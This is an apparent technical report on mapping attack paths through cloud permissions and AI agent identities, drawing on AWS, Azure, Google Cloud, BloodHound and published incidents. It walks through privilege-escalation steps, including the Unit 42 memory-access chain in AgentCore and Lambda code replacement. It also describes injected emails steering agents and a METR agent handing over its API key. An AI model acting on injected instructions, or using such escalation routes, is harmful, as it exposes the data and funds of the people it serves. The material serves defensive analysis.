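Zelkova's basic operation compares two policies. In one of Backes and colleagues' examples, policy X lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova can prove that Y permits every request that X permits. The reverse is false, because Y withholds the answers only from students, so a stranger with no connection to the university can read them.

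The method also catches errors that are hard to see in the text. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that should accept messages from one source only. One version of its policy requires the source to be present and to match. A nearly identical version requires a match only if the source is present, so anyone can write to the queue by sending a message that names no source. A check that only looks for a restriction would pass both versions, but Zelkova marks the second as open to the world.

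A solver can also handle unknown conditions more precisely than a three-valued evaluation. Suppose A's policy allows reading S only from the office network, while an organisation policy denies reading secrets from anywhere but the build network, and the two networks don't overlap. Under its stated rule, AWSHound keeps the allow and drops the denial because both are unknown, so it adds the edge to the graph. A solver that has both policies in one formula finds that no single network address satisfies both, so it rules the edge out.

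Policies can contain wildcards, which make the general problem PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" when it encounters a construct it can't handle or the solvers run out of time, and a defender shouldn't treat that result as a pass.

Zelkova was designed for single policies. The model by Barnett and colleagues combines Zelkova's results across policy types. Amazon uses the model internally to list every principal whose policies grant access to sensitive customer data.

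AWS customers use this kind of reasoning mainly through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool runs Zelkova repeatedly on a resource's policy, with increasingly specific queries, to find access from outside the account or organisation. It considers only certain conditions, mainly those that an outsider can't directly influence, and reports a finding when the result is uncertain. A finding can take up to 30 minutes to appear after a change to a resource's policy, or up to a day after a change to a resource control policy.

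In June 2025 AWS's Access Analyzer began reporting access from inside an organisation (AWS, 2025). The customer selects important resources, which at launch could be storage buckets or two kinds of database. AWS says the tool examines them daily and lists every user and role with access. It takes identity, resource and organisation policies and permissions boundaries into account, but it can't produce these findings for organisations with more than 70,000 principals. Access Analyzer also reports unused permissions and can check a proposed policy before anyone deploys it. AWS (2024) advertises these pre-deployment checks as backed by mathematical proof.

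The proof covers what the policies permit. If the shop selected bucket C for internal findings, the service's description suggests that the list would include R1 but not A. That would be correct, since AWS would refuse A's request to read C. But A can replace F's code, which runs as R1, and no policy on C reflects that. Similarly, an advance check that protects only C would presumably allow a new policy giving A control of F's code.

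*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) makes the related objection that tools like Zelkova analyse an account as it is, not as it could become after several actions. For example, a principal that can attach policies to a group can add permissions that didn't exist when the analysis ran, so the evaluator has to run again on the changed account. Proof of this kind can make individual edges more reliable, but finding a path still requires a search across them.

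### Azure and Google Cloud

The same four-part question applies in other clouds, but permissions reach a resource differently. Azure arranges resources under resource groups, subscriptions and management groups. A role assignment at any level applies to everything below it, so an agent with a reader role on a subscription can also read the settings of resources added later. Google Cloud has a similar hierarchy of organisation, folders and projects, and a resource's effective allow policy is the union of its own policy and those above it. An agent removed from a bucket's policy therefore keeps its access if it still has the same role on the project.

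In Azure and Google Cloud, resources inherit grants made at higher levels, so a graph of either environment has to trace grants down from every level above a resource. It also has to account for denials, which both providers support separately and which override the inherited grants they cover. AWS's organisation policies also apply downwards, but they only limit permissions and never grant them.

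## Whose authority an agent acts with

A policy evaluator determines what one principal may do, but a path to an outcome usually involves several principals. When the shop's agent replaces the code of function F, AWS checks the permissions of role A. When F runs that night and reads customer bucket C, AWS checks the permissions of F's role, R1, not A's.

Those two actions are separated by a change of acting identity, a point on a path where the provider authorises the next action under a different principal from the previous one. The shop's deployment path contains such changes too. Acting as role A, the agent reads token S, but the repository attributes a push made with S to the account that owns the token, and the pipeline, acting as R2, later replaces service D. Each system decides correctly about the request it receives, but nobody checks whether A should be able to cause the final action.

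Cloud accounts require these changes because every function and pipeline needs its own identity. The changes are harder to trace when an agent is involved, because many people can influence what it does and the identity it uses may belong to none of them.

### Acting for a user or acting as someone else

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries through the agent's permissions.

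Delegation on the user's behalf would have stopped the query. The user passes some of their own access to the agent, and the user's own permissions still limit what the agent can do:

delegated access = what the user may do ∩ what the user has passed on

access after a change of acting identity = what the new principal may do

The user's permissions don't appear in the second line, so the employee gains whatever the new principal has and the employee lacks.

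*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates delegation, which sets how much authority an agent receives, from identity binding, which establishes whom the agent is acting for. A company can bind identity correctly and still give the agent too much authority. For example, its log might correctly record that the agent queried the personnel database for a particular employee, even though that employee had no right to the answer.

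An agent that works through a person's logged-in browser impersonates that person to outside services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation with tokens that, like AWS's, name both the user and the agent. A service that identifies only the user can't give the agent narrower access than the user has, so an analyst should assume that an impersonating agent can do everything the user can do through that session.

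Delegation stops users from exceeding their own permissions, but it does little against a third party. When Mandiant's testers got an agent to email them a user's private data, the user was presumably entitled to see that data, so a check of the user's permissions would have passed. What delegation adds to an attack path therefore depends on where the search starts. It gives the user no new access, but it may give a stranger who can get instructions to the agent all the access that user has delegated.

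### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their own authority on behalf of other people long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics in it. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

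The user had no permission to access that file. According to Hardy, the compiler's authority came from two sources, its own licence and the person running it, and it had no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. He rejects the obvious fixes. Refusing every file in the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

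Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have supplied one for the billing records. Hardy had a stake in this conclusion because his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system based on capabilities, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on capabilities being the right remedy.

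*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. For a user U, a deputy D and a right r over an object o, a confused deputy occurs when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

and U sends D a request that causes D to exercise the right. Priv stands for everything a principal is permitted to do.

This definition also covers services that work as intended. A manager at the shop who is not allowed to read customer records can still ask for the sales report, and F then reads the records to produce the totals. F is a confused deputy by this definition, even though the shop built it to do this. A broad definition suits a search, which should find every place where one principal's request can trigger an action under another's authority. Somebody who knows the business then has to decide which of these are acceptable.

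*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from Hardy's compiler. A model's choice of action depends on its prompt and on chance. An agent's authority may come from a chain of people, agents and services, whereas the compiler's came from two sources. A harmful request can arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, without anyone calling the agent directly.

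Another difference makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply to AI agents. The compiler's author knew which write was for statistics and which was for the user, but had no way to tell the operating system. A language model may mistake something it has read for an instruction and so misjudge whose request it is carrying out, which means an agent with separate capabilities for each person it serves could still use the wrong person's.

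*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also describes an illustrative path through two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The first agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the user's restriction to reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify its caller but has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

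*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between agents generally. An agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it to act, and the second agent assumes the request is authorized. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. An agent may also be able to launch a new agent that has the permission. In AWS, it can do this only if it is allowed to pass a role.

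### Four relations to keep apart

The graph needs to record who can invoke the agent, who can edit it, whose text it reads and whom it acts as, because a single edge for "uses the agent" can't represent these cases.

| Relation | What it gives | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A person can invoke the agent | Control of the request | The agent's tools and instructions, and whether the model complies |
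| A person can edit the agent | Control of its instructions, tools or settings | Any review of the edit, and the permissions of the identity the agent acts as |
| A person can write text that the agent reads | Influence over the material the model works from | Whether the agent reads the text, and whether the model follows it |
| The agent acts as a principal | Use of that principal's permissions | That principal's effective permissions |

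The people who can send input to an agent can be quite different from those who can edit it. An agent on a shop's help page might take questions from any visitor and read tickets that anyone can email, while perhaps two engineers can edit it. It might act as a role that can look up every order. The engineers' access appears in the company's permission records, but the visitors have no cloud permissions. A graph built only from principals and policies would therefore leave the visitors out, even though the company knows least about them.

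Editing an agent is much like replacing a function's code, and the edge should be traversable for the same reason. It is less clear whether the edge for invoking an agent should be traversable. An analyst can find out what invoking a function allows by reading its code, but nobody can read an agent's instructions and establish how the model will respond to every request in ordinary language. The cautious choice is to let paths continue through invocation and record "the model complies" as a prerequisite. Paths should also continue through text that the agent reads, with the same prerequisite and a second one, that the agent will come across the text.

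### Microsoft's agent platforms

SpecterOps extended the paid edition of BloodHound to Microsoft's agent platforms in July 2026. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) explains the design. Shamir is SpecterOps's vice-president of research and development, and the post advertises the product. It is useful evidence of what these platforms allow, but it has no figures on how often companies configure them dangerously.

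The extension covers the identities that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, gives to agents. It also covers Copilot Studio, where employees can build agents; Power Automate, which runs automated workflows called flows; and part of Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications.

An agent in Copilot Studio can connect to other systems with the credentials of its maker, the person who built it. Suppose a finance manager builds an agent to answer questions about expenses and connects it to the company's documents through her own account. When a new employee asks a question, the document store checks the manager's permissions, according to Microsoft's documentation. How much the employee can extract depends on which tools the manager gave the agent, not on the employee's own permissions.

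BloodHound represents this with an AZAgent_ActsAs edge from the agent to the identity it uses. A search can then continue to whatever the manager can reach in Azure. A co-author of the agent is in a stronger position than the employee, because they may be able to change the agent's instructions or tools while it keeps using the manager's credentials.

Copilot Studio also lets a maker publish an agent that requires no login. If the agent uses the maker's credentials as well, anyone with the link may be able to reach resources through an authenticated identity. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. Either setting may be acceptable without the other, such as no login for an agent that gives out opening hours. Different teams may review the two settings separately, so both can easily be approved. Microsoft has since added administrative controls to restrict both anonymous access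 and maker credentials.

The caller's identity can also be lost when one flow starts another. A Copilot agent can start a flow, which can start a second flow with its own stored connections. The last system in the chain may then decide on a request without receiving the identity of the person who made it, so it can't check that person's permissions, as the agent in the salary example could have done.

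Blueprints concentrate authority in a different way. An agent identity blueprint in Entra can own many child identities, one for each agent made from it, and each child can hold its own roles in Entra and Azure. Shamir cites security research in which control of a blueprint allowed an attacker to log in as the identities belonging to it. A blueprint is therefore worth at least the combined permissions of its children:

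reach of the blueprint ⊇ reach of child 1 ∪ reach of child 2 ∪ …

A company might give each of twelve agents access to one department's files and regard each agent as low-risk. But whoever controls the agents' shared blueprint could read the files of all twelve departments. That access also grows whenever someone gives one of the agents another role, even though the blueprint doesn't change.

#### Relations the extension leaves out

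SpecterOps omits relations that it can't yet collect and validate reliably. BloodHound draws the AZAgent_ActsAs edge only after confirming that the agent uses something other than the caller's delegated access. The extension doesn't record who shares a connection, which identity a connection gives access to, or who has permission only to run a flow. In Foundry, it covers projects and account-level role assignments. Support for Foundry's agents and their identities, project-level role assignments, and links between agents is still under development.

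These omissions affect some of the cases Shamir stresses most. The extension records flows and the connections they use, but without an edge from a connection to its identity, a path through a flow would seem to stop just before the acting identity changes. His summary of the extension's coverage also doesn't include the text an agent reads, so a search wouldn't show that an outsider can reach an agent by emailing it.

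AWSHound, from the same company, instead keeps a permission whose conditions it can't check. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only when its edges are defensible, and omitting guesses does save defenders from chasing false paths. But then a path may be missing either because the configuration blocks it or because BloodHound didn't check for it. An edge marked "unconfirmed" would let a defender tell these cases apart, and it would suit an agent platform better because so many of the relations are still unmapped.

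### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

In Copilot Studio, the problem arises when makers lend an agent their own access, but in AgentCore it can come from a default. AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and its supporting resources, including an execution role. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the automatically created role had permissions covering resources across the whole account, including those of other agents.

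With this role, an agent could read and alter the memory of any other AgentCore agent in the account, including past conversations with users. It could also invoke any other agent, run code in any code interpreter, and download container images from any repository in the account, even images unrelated to agents.

Memory had one remaining obstacle, since a caller has to know the identifier of the memory store it wants. Unit 42 got past this in three steps:

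1. The first agent's role downloads the container image of another agent.
2. The image's configuration contains the identifier of that agent's memory store.
3. The first agent's role uses the identifier to read or change the stored conversations.

AWS authorises every request in this chain under the first agent's role, so an accurate list of that role's effective permissions would have shown that the agent could access other agents' memories. The obscure identifier gave little protection, because the same role could read it from where it was recorded.

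If someone alters the stored conversations, the second agent may later read the false history and act on it under its own role, so the attack continues under a different identity. In the graph, write access to an agent's memory is the same kind of edge as other text the agent reads, and it is just as uncertain whether the model will follow it.

A code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent can run code. Sonrai Security, which sells software for managing cloud permissions, explains in *AWS AgentCore* that any principal with the right permission can invoke one, whether or not it is an agent. AWS's default interpreter comes with no credentials, but a customer can create a custom one with an execution role, and whatever code the caller sends then runs with that role. Sonrai concludes that permission to invoke a custom interpreter is in effect permission to take on its role. An attack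 graph should therefore include a traversable edge from any principal with that permission to the role.

In the interpreter's more restrictive "Sandbox" network setting, Sonrai found that many calls to AWS services failed but several storage operations still worked. When Sonrai wrote, AWS didn't support resource policies for AgentCore, so an interpreter's owner couldn't attach a list of permitted callers to it. AWS's activity log left out invocations unless the customer turned on an additional paid type of logging. Taking on a role through the interpreter also avoided the trust policy check that an ordinary attempt would face.

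Similarly, AWS warns that code running inside an agent's AgentCore runtime can obtain the runtime's execution role. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, published by BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, confirms this. The edge to the role should therefore start at the runtime rather than the model.

Unit 42 named its finding "Agent God Mode", which overstates it. The excess permissions it describes cover AgentCore resources and container images. Whether an attacker could then reach a customer database depends on what the account's other agents and interpreters can access. In a trial account with one agent and the default interpreter, the toolkit's role might give an attacker very little extra access.

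Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025 and received clarifications in January 2026. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 mentions no change to the default role. The warning helps people who read it before they deploy, but an agent that began as a trial may still have the automatically created role in production. A company has to check the agent's role to find out.

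### Google's Vertex AI

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes another powerful default in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems. Agents there could run under a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. A tool in a test agent revealed the service agent's credentials, which let the researchers read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project.

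The researchers could also reach some of Google's own resources. The credentials let them download restricted container images and see the names of others. They also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted the agent. Those files mentioned another restricted bucket, but Google's access controls kept the researchers out of it.

The researchers wrote and deployed the agent themselves, so the test doesn't show that a stranger could have extracted the credentials from someone else's agent. The finding still matters to a company where more people can deploy agents than can read its storage, because deploying an agent gives them access to that storage. Unit 42 also suggests that an attacker could publish a ready-made agent and wait for a developer to install it. XM Cyber, which sells attack-path software, separately reported that users with minimal permissions could take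 over highly privileged service agents in Vertex AI.

A customer may not think of a service agent as one of its own identities, because the customer didn't create it. An analyst who lists only the service accounts that the company's staff set up would omit the service agent, and the graph would show no route from the AI agent to storage.

The credentials also carried broad scopes for Google Workspace, the company's email, calendar and document services. A scope limits which Google services a token can be used with, and it grants nothing without a matching permission:

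access = the token's scope covers the service ∩ the identity has permission to use it

Google doesn't grant the Workspace permissions by default, so the agent couldn't read anyone's email. The broad scopes were therefore not an open path when Unit 42 found them, and a graph shouldn't show them as one. Unit 42 fairly objects that customers couldn't edit the scopes. That left the missing permissions as the mailboxes' only protection, and someone could remove it by granting a permission for an unrelated reason.

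In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. It also told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker could not use one customer's agent to tamper with the software other customers run. Google has since changed its process for deploying agents, and Unit 42 says its original code may no longer work. All of this comes from Unit 42's account.

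### An agent that gave away its key

The findings about AgentCore and Vertex AI come from researchers testing their own deployments. But in March 2026, a real attacker stole a credential from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal virtual machine rented from AWS, and had deliberately made it reachable from the internet behind a Google login. The machine held a key to METR's general account with a model provider, which gave access to publicly available models.

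The researcher had built the application largely by prompting an AI model. A fault in the application silently turned off the login check, leaving the system open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for ones likely to hold AI keys. The attacker asked an agent on the machine for its provider key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also set up lasting access to the machine and kept using the stolen key for three weeks.

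METR estimates that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the provider had given METR for free. The usage didn't stand out because METR runs large evaluations and was used to heavy traffic and spurious errors. Not every user of its internal dashboard could see the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR also received no bill that could have revealed the usage, because the credits were free, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR believes the attacker didn't access any sensitive information.

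Other companies have lost money in the same way. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud environments to use the victims' computing and AI quotas. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and the worst reached $1 million. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's finding that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during the year. Unlike Google and Mandiant, METR had no product to promote when it published its own mistake.

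METR's agent had become the kind of bridge Shamir describes, connecting anonymous callers to an authenticated account. Only the login check separated them, and the graph would have needed to record it as a prerequisite that could fail. The key made matters worse because METR's attacker could use it from anywhere, so closing the website wouldn't have ended the theft unless METR also cancelled the key. By contrast, a caller who borrows a Copilot agent's connection has to go through the agent and loses access when someone shuts it down.

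A graph of METR's own cloud accounts would probably not have shown the path, because the machine belonged to the researcher. METR afterwards tightened its rules for putting its credentials on equipment it doesn't own and began reviewing applications before researchers make them public. It also added spending alerts to keys where the provider allows them.

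## What each step of a path requires

METR's attacker got the key because the agent had it and the login check was off. Most steps on an attack path likewise depend on several facts, and an edge between two nodes doesn't show them all. To tell whether a step would work, an analyst needs a list of everything that must be true.

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) announced a public catalogue of such lists for AWS. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, but the catalogue is open source and anyone can propose a correction. The catalogue covers privilege escalation, in which a principal uses the permissions it has to gain ones it lacks. Spencer Gietzen, a security researcher, described 21 ways of doing this in 2018. The catalogue had 65 at launch, including 27 that none of the open-source tools Datadog evaluated could detect.

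### Permissions and conditions of the environment

Each entry in the catalogue lists required permissions, additional permissions and prerequisites. For example, one entry describes starting a new virtual machine with a more powerful role. The principal must have permission to launch machines and pass the role. Permission to list the account's roles is additional, because it helps an attacker choose a role but isn't necessary. The prerequisites are that some role trusts the virtual machine service and has an instance profile, which AWS uses to attach a role to a machine. To gain administrator access this way, the attacker also needs that role to have administrator access.

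Datadog uses "prerequisites" only for circumstances outside the attacker's own permissions. An attack graph also has to track those permissions, so in this report "prerequisites" covers both, and the outside circumstances are called "conditions of the environment".

A required permission is one whose removal makes the step fail. Work on attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller ones, uses the same idea. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) gives the example of a thief who can get a PIN by one method alone, or by intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption together. Doing all three also works, but that attack isn't minimal, because the thief could drop part of it and still succeed. If a catalogue wrongly listed a helpful permission as required, a tool built on it would miss every principal that lacks that permission but could still escalate.

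*Pathfinding Labs* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes how Datadog researchers built a small AWS environment for each path in the company's catalogue and wrote a script that carries out the escalation there. This is good evidence that the facts listed for each path are enough for the escalation to work. Showing that each fact is necessary would require more runs, each with one fact removed.

Datadog Security Labs sorts the paths into five categories, which depend on the environment in different ways.

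| Category | What the principal does | What the environment must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-escalation | Changes its own permissions, for example by rewriting a policy attached to it | Little beyond that policy |
| Principal access | Gets into another principal directly, for example by creating an access key for another user | Another user or role worth getting into |
| New PassRole | Creates something that runs code and gives it a more powerful role | A role that trusts the service involved |
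| Existing PassRole | Changes something that already runs code under a role | A function or other resource that already has a useful role |
| Credential access | Reads a place where credentials may be stored | A working credential in that place |

Fact a1 in the example shop, A's permission to replace the code of F, belongs under existing PassRole. The name is confusing, because these paths don't need permission to pass a role. SRA Labs, which publishes an open-source tool for mapping AWS accounts, explains that passing a role is not a separate operation. AWS checks for the permission when a principal does something that assigns a role, such as creating a function. The attacker must also be able to influence what the function or machine does once it has the role. SRA Labs says that AWS does not officially document which operations make this check, but AWS does list the permissions behind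 each Lambda operation. The list includes permission to pass a role for changing a function's configuration, which can include changing its role, but not for replacing its code. Somebody assigned R1 to F when setting it up, so A can use R1 without assigning anything.

Agent platforms offer both kinds of PassRole path. For one entry in the catalogue, the caller needs permission to pass a role, create an AgentCore code interpreter, start a session and run code in it. Sonrai's finding about custom interpreters is an example of the other kind, where the interpreter already exists and has its role, so the caller only has to use it.

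Fact a2, A's permission to read secret S, falls in the credential access category. Datadog's catalogue had no credential access paths at launch because Datadog was unsure whether they belonged there. But the shop's deployment path begins with reading a token, so an analyst can't leave the category out.

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, also arrived at five categories. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates for how permissions move from one entity to another. Because they started from the full list of operations, they are less likely to overlook one that nobody has yet thought to abuse than Datadog, which started from known paths. But templates and catalogue entries are different units, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how much Datadog has missed.

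### Replacing a function's code

Datadog describes what could still prevent an escalation when a principal is allowed to replace the code of every function in an account. If the account has no functions, there is no code to replace. If the functions have no roles, the principal can run its own code but gains no AWS permissions. If none of the roles is an administrator, the principal gains only those roles' permissions. And if nothing invokes the changed function, the new code never runs.

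For each path, Datadog therefore gives one set of prerequisites for becoming an administrator and a smaller set for gaining any additional permissions. A company that checked only for administrator access would miss the shop's agent, because R1 is not an administrator. But R1 can read every customer record, so an attacker who gained access to it could steal that data.

The schedule in fact f1 meets the last condition, since it runs F every night. If the shop cancelled the schedule, A could still replace F's code but would have to wait for someone else to run it, unless A also had permission to invoke F. Datadog lists the combination of permissions to replace a function's code and invoke it as a variant of the original path, with its own identifier, because tools differ in which variants they detect. A tool that recognised only this combination wouldn't flag the shop's agent, which can't invoke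 F, even though the schedule runs F for it.

Other settings can add a prerequisite. According to AWS's *UpdateFunctionCode*, if a function has code signing turned on, its replacement code must carry a trusted publisher's signature. That would stop a stranger who had stolen A's credentials but couldn't get code signed. It might not stop the agent itself, which maintains F, because the shop's release process might sign whatever the agent submits. Grzelak (2026), in *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*, shows that permission to change a function's configuration can give the same control as replacing its code, although the function still has to run afterwards.

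### The intrusion of November 2025

On 28 November 2025 an intruder found all the conditions for this escalation in one AWS account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the account's activity log. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

The intruder began with working keys left in public storage buckets, alongside reference material for AI models. The keys belonged to a user that the victim had probably created so that functions could run AI tasks. That user had the sort of permissions a company might give an agent, including the ability to replace functions' code and change their settings.

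The account contained a function called EC2-init, whose execution role had administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code three times. The first version tried to take over a user called adminGH, who lacked administrator rights. A later version created an access key for a user who had them, and the function returned the new key in its reply. Brucato and Clark report that the successful run came eight minutes after the theft of the original keys. By the eleventh minute the intruder was using the new key to create another administrator.

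In Datadog's terms, the function existed, its role had administrator access and the intruder could get it to run. Functions stop after three seconds by default, which could have been too short for the new code. Here too, the intruder used a second permission to remove a prerequisite, raising the limit to 30 seconds with the permission to change settings.

The stolen credentials also let the intruder read most of the account's configuration. That probably helped the intruder find the function so quickly, but Datadog would class such permissions as additional, since someone who already knew the function's name wouldn't have needed them. Brucato and Clark think a language model assisted the intruder. Their evidence includes the speed of the attack, attempts to access accounts using made-up account numbers, and a script that refers to a nonexistent code repository. They may well be right, but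 the permissions would have worked just as well for someone without a language model.

EC2-init returned its result to whoever invoked it, so the intruder's code didn't need to contact an outside server. The shop's agent, A, can't currently invoke F, so code it planted in F would need F's outside connection (fact e1) to get the records out. If the shop let A invoke F, perhaps to test its changes, F could return the records in its reply. The records would count as disclosed once they reached A, and A would need neither the schedule nor the outside connection.

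A time limit is hard to spot in a permission list. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system for building practice networks with known attack paths, separates what an attacker must already hold from runtime dependencies, the conditions an attack needs to still work once the pieces are put together. Designers can check some of these conditions in advance, but others emerge only when everything is running. In RangeFactory, a gained capability can support the next step only if someone has verified it. This rule suits a practice network, which must be possible to complete. It would be too strict for a defender, who would miss the shop's data-loss path until someone had tested e1.

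### Steps as rules

An analyst can write a step's requirements as a rule such as "X follows if P, Q and T all hold". This practice predates cloud attack graphs. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) traces automatic attack-graph generation back to Phillips and Swiler, and notes that some later systems wrote their rules in Datalog, a language for logical deduction.

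Several rules can have the same conclusion. The shop's agent can control F by replacing its code directly, for example, but role R2 can replace that code too:

control of F = (control of A and a1) or (control of R2 and d2)

A set of rules like this can be drawn as an AND/OR graph. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) uses OR nodes where there are alternative routes to the same place and AND nodes where an attacker must complete every step. In the shop, control of F is an OR node with two AND nodes beneath it, one for each pair of brackets.

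The shop needs eight rules for somebody who starts with control of A.

| Rule | Conclusion | Follows if all of these hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of F | Control of A, a1 (A may replace F's code) |
| 2 | Control of F | Control of R2, d2 (R2 may replace F's code) |
| 3 | Control of R1 | Control of F, f1 (a schedule runs F), f2 (F runs as R1) |
| 4 | Plaintext of C | Control of R1, r1 (R1 may read C), r2 (R1 may decrypt with C's key) |
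| 5 | Data loss | Plaintext of C, e1 (F can send traffic out) |
| 6 | Possession of token S | Control of A, a2 (A may read S) |
| 7 | Control of R2 | Possession of S, s1 (S can push to G), g1 (a push starts the pipeline), g2 (R2 trusts the pipeline) |
| 8 | Unauthorised deployment | Control of R2, d1 (R2 may replace D) |

Controlling F here means being able to choose its code, so the schedule doesn't appear until rule 3. Controlling R1 means being able to act as R1, even if only from inside F. Rule 8 doesn't include a missing approval because g1 and g2 let a change reach R2 from a branch that nobody reviews. The contractors' access to S (fact c1) would add a ninth rule with the same conclusion as rule 6, but that rule is left out because these rules start from the agent.

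Rules can also give one action different results in different circumstances. In *SPEAR* (2025), an attack can have several sets of preconditions, each with its own consequences. Datadog's two sets of prerequisites fit this pattern. An attacker who replaces a function's code gains the permissions of the function's role, and if that role is an administrator, the attacker gains control of the whole account.

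The eight rules leave out some of the effects an attack would have on the shop. *Safety Graph* (2026) describes an attack by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, new code in F might stop the nightly sales report, so it would no longer be true that the report runs. None of the eight rules uses that fact, so leaving it out doesn't change any conclusion, although a missing report might alert the shop's staff.

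The rules also ignore the order of steps. Rule 3 works only if the schedule runs F after someone has changed the code. A nightly schedule guarantees this within a day, but a single scheduled run that finished last week wouldn't help an attacker. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation* has a separate kind of AND node for steps that must happen in sequence.

### Where a plain path search goes wrong

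In the shop, a plain path search finds a chain of edges from A to F to R1 to C, which leads to data loss as long as every fact in the table holds.

Suppose the shop removes r2, so R1 can no longer use the decryption key. The edge from R1 to C depends on r1, which hasn't changed, so the search still finds a path from A to the bucket. But the data stays encrypted, so rule 4 fails, and rule 5 fails with it. A defender who reran the search after removing r2 would wrongly conclude that the change had achieved nothing. Cancelling the schedule would have a similar result, because the condition f1 has no edge of its own.

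*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) handles this by using a hypergraph, in which one edge can join more than two nodes, and by accepting a path only if every constraint along it holds. If decryption were one of the constraints, removing r2 would also remove the path to C.

A search for single paths can also miss a real danger. Suppose the shop encrypts its records before storing them, and R1 can copy them but only R2 can decrypt them. Rule 4 would then require control of both roles. A can control R1 by changing F's code and R2 by using the token, so the records are still exposed. A path search would show one path to the bucket and another to the key. A reviewer who looked at each path separately might dismiss the first because R1 can't decrypt the records and the second because R2 can't read the bucket.

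### Composite edges

AWSHound adds what SpecterOps calls a "composite edge" when a principal can create a role, give it administrator permissions and assume it. None of the three permissions is enough by itself. A principal that can only create a role gets one that has no permissions and that nobody can assume. Permission to attach a policy helps only if the principal already has access to a role, and permission to assume roles helps only if some role trusts the principal. A principal with all three doesn't need a suitable existing role, because it can create one and name itself in the trust policy.

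As a rule, this reads:

control of the account follows if control of X, and X may create roles, and X may attach policies to them, and X may take them on

AWSHound tests these conditions when it builds the graph. In SpecterOps's demonstration account, one path starts at a function exposed to the internet, moves to the function's role, then to a deployment role, and finally, through a composite edge, to the whole account.

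SpecterOps's BloodHound graph for Jamf, a service for managing Apple devices, has two edges that show how an extra permission can remove a prerequisite. In the first, the principal can create both program logins and roles for them, so it can give a new login any permissions. In the second, it can create only the logins, so at least one role must already exist for it to assign. Both edges end at the company's whole Jamf system. This may overstate the danger of the second edge, since the principal gains only what an existing role allows, which could be very little.

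A tool can also check combinations of permissions when someone runs a search. Prowler's *attack paths queries* does this for escalations that need several permissions, such as passing a role and creating a resource to receive it, and returns a path only if the principal has them all. This avoids storing extra edges, but each combination is checked only by the queries written for it, whereas every path search on the graph can use a composite edge.

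The shop could use a composite edge for "R1 can read C in plaintext", drawn only if r1 and r2 both hold. When the shop removed r2, the edge would disappear and the path search would give the right answer. A composite edge wouldn't help if R1 could copy the records and only R2 could decrypt them, because neither role alone meets both conditions. The tool could draw the edge from A instead, but it would first have to establish that A can gain control of both roles, which is what the search is meant to find out.

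## Searching forward from the agent and backward from the outcome

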